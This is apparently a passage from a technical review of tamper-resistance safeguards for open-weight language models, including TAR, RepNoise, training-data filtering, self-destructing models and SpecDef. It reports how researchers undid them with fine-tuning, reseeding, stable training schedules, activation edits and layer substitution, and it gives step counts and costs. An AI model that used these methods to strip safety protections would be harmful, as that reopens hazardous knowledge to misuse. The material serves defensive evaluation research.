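1. In the inner loop, TAR copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. It measures how well the attack worked and calculates which change to the weights would have made it work less well.
3. In the outer loop, it applies that change to the original model, along with a second change that preserves ordinary abilities. It then discards the copy and starts again, for 750 rounds in total.

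Written as a formula, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, L_TR is low when the attack has failed, L_retain is low when ordinary abilities are intact, and the two λ values set the balance.

Calculating exactly how the result of 64 attack steps depends on the starting weights would take a great deal of computation, so TAR assumes that any change to a starting weight produces the same change in the attacked weight. For example, suppose an attack moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.58, and L_TR would be lower if the attacked weight were slightly smaller. TAR then lowers the original weight from 0.50.

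The choice of L_TR matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for high training error during the attack, the error rose sharply in the attacker's first few steps but was low again later. Rewarding high entropy, which means that the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over many tokens, worked better. With this loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed from start to finish.

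"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 attacks per subject and compared it with other methods, including RMU. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP questions, where guessing scores 25%, and on MMLU, excluding subjects related to those in WMDP.

| Subject | No safeguard (%) | RMU after attacks (%) | TAR before attacks (%) | TAR after attacks (%) | MMLU, without and with TAR (%) |
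|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

On average, the attacks almost completely undid RMU but restored little of what TAR had suppressed. TAR lowered general accuracy by an average of 10.6 points, about a quarter of the model's margin over guessing. TAR was less effective at protecting refusal. After tampering, prompts designed to get past refusal succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% without it.

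Averages are a poor measure of security because an attacker needs only one method that works. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 27% accuracy and two restore it to 65%. The average is below 30%, but anyone who tries one of those two attacks recovers the knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues report, for example, that TAR was less reliable against LoRA and similar fine-tuning methods. Qi and colleagues note that only two of the 28 attacks in the version they examined used LoRA, and both broke the safeguard.

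### Running the same attacks again

Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks on TAR's biology model, five times each with different random seeds. In the original paper, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had reached about 45%. In the new runs, the best result for each attack was above 60%. The original figures were within the range of the new ones, but they understated what a persistent attacker could do. If an attack works in one run out of five, someone who tries it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

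Qi and colleagues found the same problem with RepNoise, a method that pushes a model's internal vectors for harmful text towards noise. The original tests always presented the training examples in the same order. When they shuffled the examples, the most successful of five runs at two of the three learning rates made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

They also looked into why TAR sometimes worked. In the attacks it resisted best, the gradients exploded during the first few steps, and the resulting large updates probably damaged the model. When they used a more stable training schedule, the explosion mostly disappeared and the attack consistently recovered most of the hazardous knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen the entropy loss partly to avoid relying on an early explosion, but the finished model seems to have relied on one anyway.

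The knowledge was still in the weights. Fine-tuning on the text TAR was trained to preserve, rather than on the hazardous text, also largely restored accuracy on the biology questions. For RepNoise, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's ability to answer harmful requests.

TAR also reduced general ability much more than the MMLU scores indicate. In the later of two released biology models, accuracy fell from the original model's 65.7% to 55.0% on MMLU, but from 74.4% to 4.8% on school maths problems and from 54.7% to 21.1% on programming problems. The model often wrote nonsense, even when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

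Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared TAR with seven other unlearning methods in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied each to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 70% on the WMDP biology questions, and tried 11 attacks. Their fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. The table shows four of the methods.

| Method | WMDP biology before attack (%) | After the best tampering attack (%) | Conversation score (0 to 1) |
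|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70 | 71 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26 | 57 | 0.68 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 66 | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24 | 71 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28 | 36 | 0.12 |

For six of the eight methods, a single fine-tuning step could raise accuracy by more than 25 points. TAR resisted fine-tuning much better, but Che and colleagues consider this unremarkable because the TAR model could barely hold a conversation.

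These tests are also useful to companies that keep their weights private. In 64 of the 65 models that Che and colleagues tested, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt-based attacks. A developer can therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might bring out.

### Comparing defences in 2026

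Developers of these defences have often reported resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that in tests by other researchers, the best methods withstood only several hundred. To make results comparable, Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights, including five with added defences. They tried 40 settings for each attack on each model. Among the settings that lowered the model's score on a hard knowledge test by no more than a tenth, they kept the one that most increased compliance with harmful requests.

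All 21 models had at least one serious weakness, with worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the model it protected scored about 18% on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test. Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought the harmfulness score to 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version.

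Some defences did help against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. This attack is closer to what happens when a company fine-tunes a model on its own data that accidentally includes a few bad examples. Hossain and colleagues tuned one of these defences, Booster, and it reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after the weaker attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster made little difference against the full-strength attack.

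### Leaving the knowledge out

TAR is meant to stop a model from recovering what it has learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed text about hazardous biology from the training data so that the model would never learn it. Selective gradient masking keeps such text but confines the knowledge to removable weights during training.

They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. To filter the data, they compiled a list of key terms from scientific papers on biological threats and flagged any document containing at least two of them. The strictest version of the filter discarded all flagged documents, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version, which they used only in the final phase of training, passed flagged documents to a small language model trained to recognize hazardous biology. This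 took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Even then, the filtered models had much less knowledge of hazardous biology than the unfiltered one. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not change the filtered models' knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text.

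This resistance is much stronger than any shown by methods applied after training. However, the attacks used modest resources, since each took about 17 hours on two graphics chips and the 305 million tokens were less than 0.06% of the amount used to train the model.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues got a less encouraging result in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026). At the highest learning rate they tried, a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* reached 62% on the WMDP biology questions after about 126 steps. At the next highest rate, it was still at 48% after 510 steps.

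The two results are hard to compare because the tests differ. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the full question set, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also stopped training their unfiltered model once it reached about 50% on the full set. A filtered model that scores 62% therefore outscores the unfiltered one. It may have learned new biology, or it may only have become better at answering this kind of question. Running both versions of the test after the same fine-tuning would help distinguish these explanations.

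Filtering can't stop a model from using knowledge that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models the abstract that contained each answer. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when someone fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract with the question. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model much, but the model could still help if it can explain the passage or combine it with others.

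They also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping to make the truth harder to relearn. This gave no clear benefit and often raised scores on the test, perhaps because the false documents still made the model more familiar with the subject.

Filtering also suits rare knowledge better than common skills. Writing a fraudulent email takes little more than the ability to write an ordinary one, so there is no separate body of text to remove. Even for rare knowledge, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that removing the information doesn't guarantee that a model resists tampering. One reason is that a capable model can relearn the subject from new data, and its general knowledge may help it do so quickly.

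### Making tampering ruin the model

The discovery of super weights and critical neurons suggests another approach. If a model can't write a sentence without these components, a developer might build the safeguard into them, so that removing it would also break the model.

People who misuse an open-weight model want its general abilities, which cost millions of dollars to create. A safeguard that only hides hazardous knowledge leaves those abilities intact for an attacker to build on. If tampering destroyed them, the attacker would gain nothing, so the safeguard wouldn't need to erase the hazardous knowledge.

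*Self-Destructing Models* (2022) proposed a tamper-resistant safeguard before anyone had described super weights. Its method simulates harmful fine-tuning during training, much as TAR later did, and aims to produce a model that people can adapt to useful tasks but not to harmful ones. The stated goal is to increase the computing power, data and skill needed for misuse, as a supplement to access controls.

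More recent methods try to make the model break under harmful fine-tuning. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) builds in "gradient traps", so that updates that make the model more harmful also damage its general abilities. *CTRAP* (2025) simulates a step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to respond by repeating a fixed token. It reports strong protection in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B, and argues that collapse works however intense the attack is because it removes the abilities an attacker wants to exploit.

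These methods train a model to be fragile when someone fine-tunes it in certain ways. They don't tie refusal to a known critical part such as a super weight, and it is unclear how a developer would do that. The super weight helps produce a large constant that the model needs to process nearly all text, while refusal has to depend on the content of the request. The developer would have to make refusal and the constant depend on the same weights, and make it impossible to adjust one without the other.

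Even if a developer managed this, an attacker could fine-tune the model without changing the critical part. LoRA fine-tuning improved OLMo-1B's answers without changing its super weights, and fine-tuning removed Llama-2-Chat's refusals even with two thirds of its weights frozen.

Some attacks don't involve fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) criticises defences for assuming that an attacker has to teach the model something harmful, when the attacker may only need to elicit an ability it already has. Łucki and colleagues, for example, restored the RMU model's hazardous knowledge by changing only its activations, so a defence that only fine-tuning can trigger would not have stopped them.

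Collapse is also a weak deterrent because it is easy to notice and easy to recover from. An attacker who ruins a model can start again from a clean copy with different settings. Careless fine-tuning can already ruin ordinary models. When Hossain and colleagues chose settings only for harmfulness, Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. They avoided such damage by rejecting any settings that lowered the score too far. A self-destructing model has to collapse under every setting that makes it harmful, because an attacker will search for exceptions.

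Hossain and colleagues tested one of the recent self-destructing methods, SDD, against this kind of search. SDD is meant to make a model's answers worse as someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. After malicious attacks, the average harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with SDD was within 0.04 of the undefended models'. They did not test the methods from *Self-Destructive Language Model* or *CTRAP*, which might do better but could also fail as TAR did. TAR's resistance came partly from updates that wrecked the model, and a more stable training schedule got around it.

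Finally, an attacker may be able to repair a part that does break. The laptop repair of OLMo-1B used the intact model as a teacher, and an attacker with a clean copy could use it the same way.

### Making retraining unstable

The most precise attempt to make retraining fail changes the scale of the weights. Rosati and colleagues start from a standard result in optimisation. Training needs smaller steps where the error curves sharply, because a large step overshoots. For the best method that uses only gradients, on a simple bowl-shaped problem, the number of steps that guarantees an error within ε of the minimum is about

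√(2L × d² / ε) − 1

where L is the greatest curvature and d is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. A developer has little control over d, since a pretrained model is usually already close to weights that do well on a new task. But L can be made as large as the developer likes. Multiplying it by 10,000 multiplies the number of steps by about 100.

The SpecDef method raises the curvature without changing what the model does. In a few layers, it greatly increases amplification along the directions that each layer already amplifies most, then inserts an extra layer that shrinks the result back to normal.

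A model with two weights shows the effect. Its output is a × b, with a = 1 and b = 0.5, and someone wants to train b until the output is 1. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, the first gradient is −0.5, so b moves to 0.55 and the output gets closer to 1. If a is first multiplied by 1,000 and b divided by 1,000, the output is still 0.5, but the gradient is −500. The same step size then moves b to about 50, and the output jumps to about 50,000. Training is now stable only with a step size below 0.000002. In a real network, steps that small can be too small to have any effect.

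SpecDef worked well against ordinary retraining. Rosati and colleagues applied it to a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which ELM, another unlearning method, had removed hazardous biology knowledge. Without SpecDef, the model relearned it in 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With a multiplier of 10,000 on just five layers, training broke the model within about ten steps at every learning rate. The model's scores on ordinary tests barely changed, and applying the method to a model with 20 billion weights took under 15 seconds. However, too small a multiplier can make relearning easier, because larger gradients sometimes speed up training.

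Unlike most work in this area, the paper also proves how its own defence fails. An attacker who knows about the method can replace each enlarged layer with several that amplify less. For example, three layers in a row that each amplify their input 100 times can replace one that amplifies it a million times. In general, k layers can replace one that amplifies its input M times if each amplifies it by the kth root of M. The model grows in proportion to k, so the attacker needs only a few more layers to counter an enormous increase in the multiplier.

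Rosati and colleagues measured this overhead on SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights. Without SpecDef, ten fine-tuning steps were enough to remove its refusals. With SpecDef on every layer, an attacker had to make the model about four times larger to undo a multiplier of 100,000, and ten times larger for a multiplier of ten million. In one case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Many home computers could still manage that. They also acknowledge that an attacker could get around the method more simply by combining each inserted layer with the enlarged one beside it. That would presumably take even less memory and time.

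The proof covers methods that work by slowing down training. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such methods can't provide security against a skilled attacker, but they still see a use for SpecDef in preventing accidents, such as a company unintentionally removing a model's refusals while fine-tuning it.

SpecDef would limit ordinary users, because it blocks useful training as well as harmful training. Simply rounding the weights also destroys the protected model, so users could not run a smaller version of it.

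### What it costs to undo a safeguard

The reported budgets come from different models and tests, so they give only a rough idea of relative costs.

| Safeguard | Reported attack budget and result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Most unlearning methods | Undone with at most 16 steps and 128 examples | Che and colleagues |
| TAR | Undone in about 66 to 126 steps at four of five learning rates | Rosati and colleagues |
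| TAR | Undone in the best of five runs of 1,000 steps | Qi and colleagues |
| SpecDef | Undone by making a small model four to ten times larger | Rosati and colleagues |
| Filtered training data | Withstood 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens | O'Brien and colleagues |

Training the model in *Deep Ignorance* from scratch took 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the largest attack in the table, and an attack of a few hundred steps is smaller still. The objection to tying safeguards to critical parts therefore applies to every method here that acts on a finished model. Although the model may be easy to break, working around the safeguard takes a tiny fraction of the training needed to replace the model.

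At the four learning rates where TAR failed, undoing it took roughly two to three times as many steps as undoing RMU. But RMU can be undone in a few dozen steps, so doubling or tripling that number deters hardly anyone, and TAR did far more damage to the model's usefulness. Filtering is the only method in the table that made retraining much harder while leaving general ability intact, because the attacker has to teach the model knowledge it never learned.

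The technical reports for most leading open-weight models don't include any tampering tests, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), so it is hard to compare these models' resistance to tampering. The paper adds that nobody yet knows whether a model can be made resistant enough to meaningfully hinder misuse.
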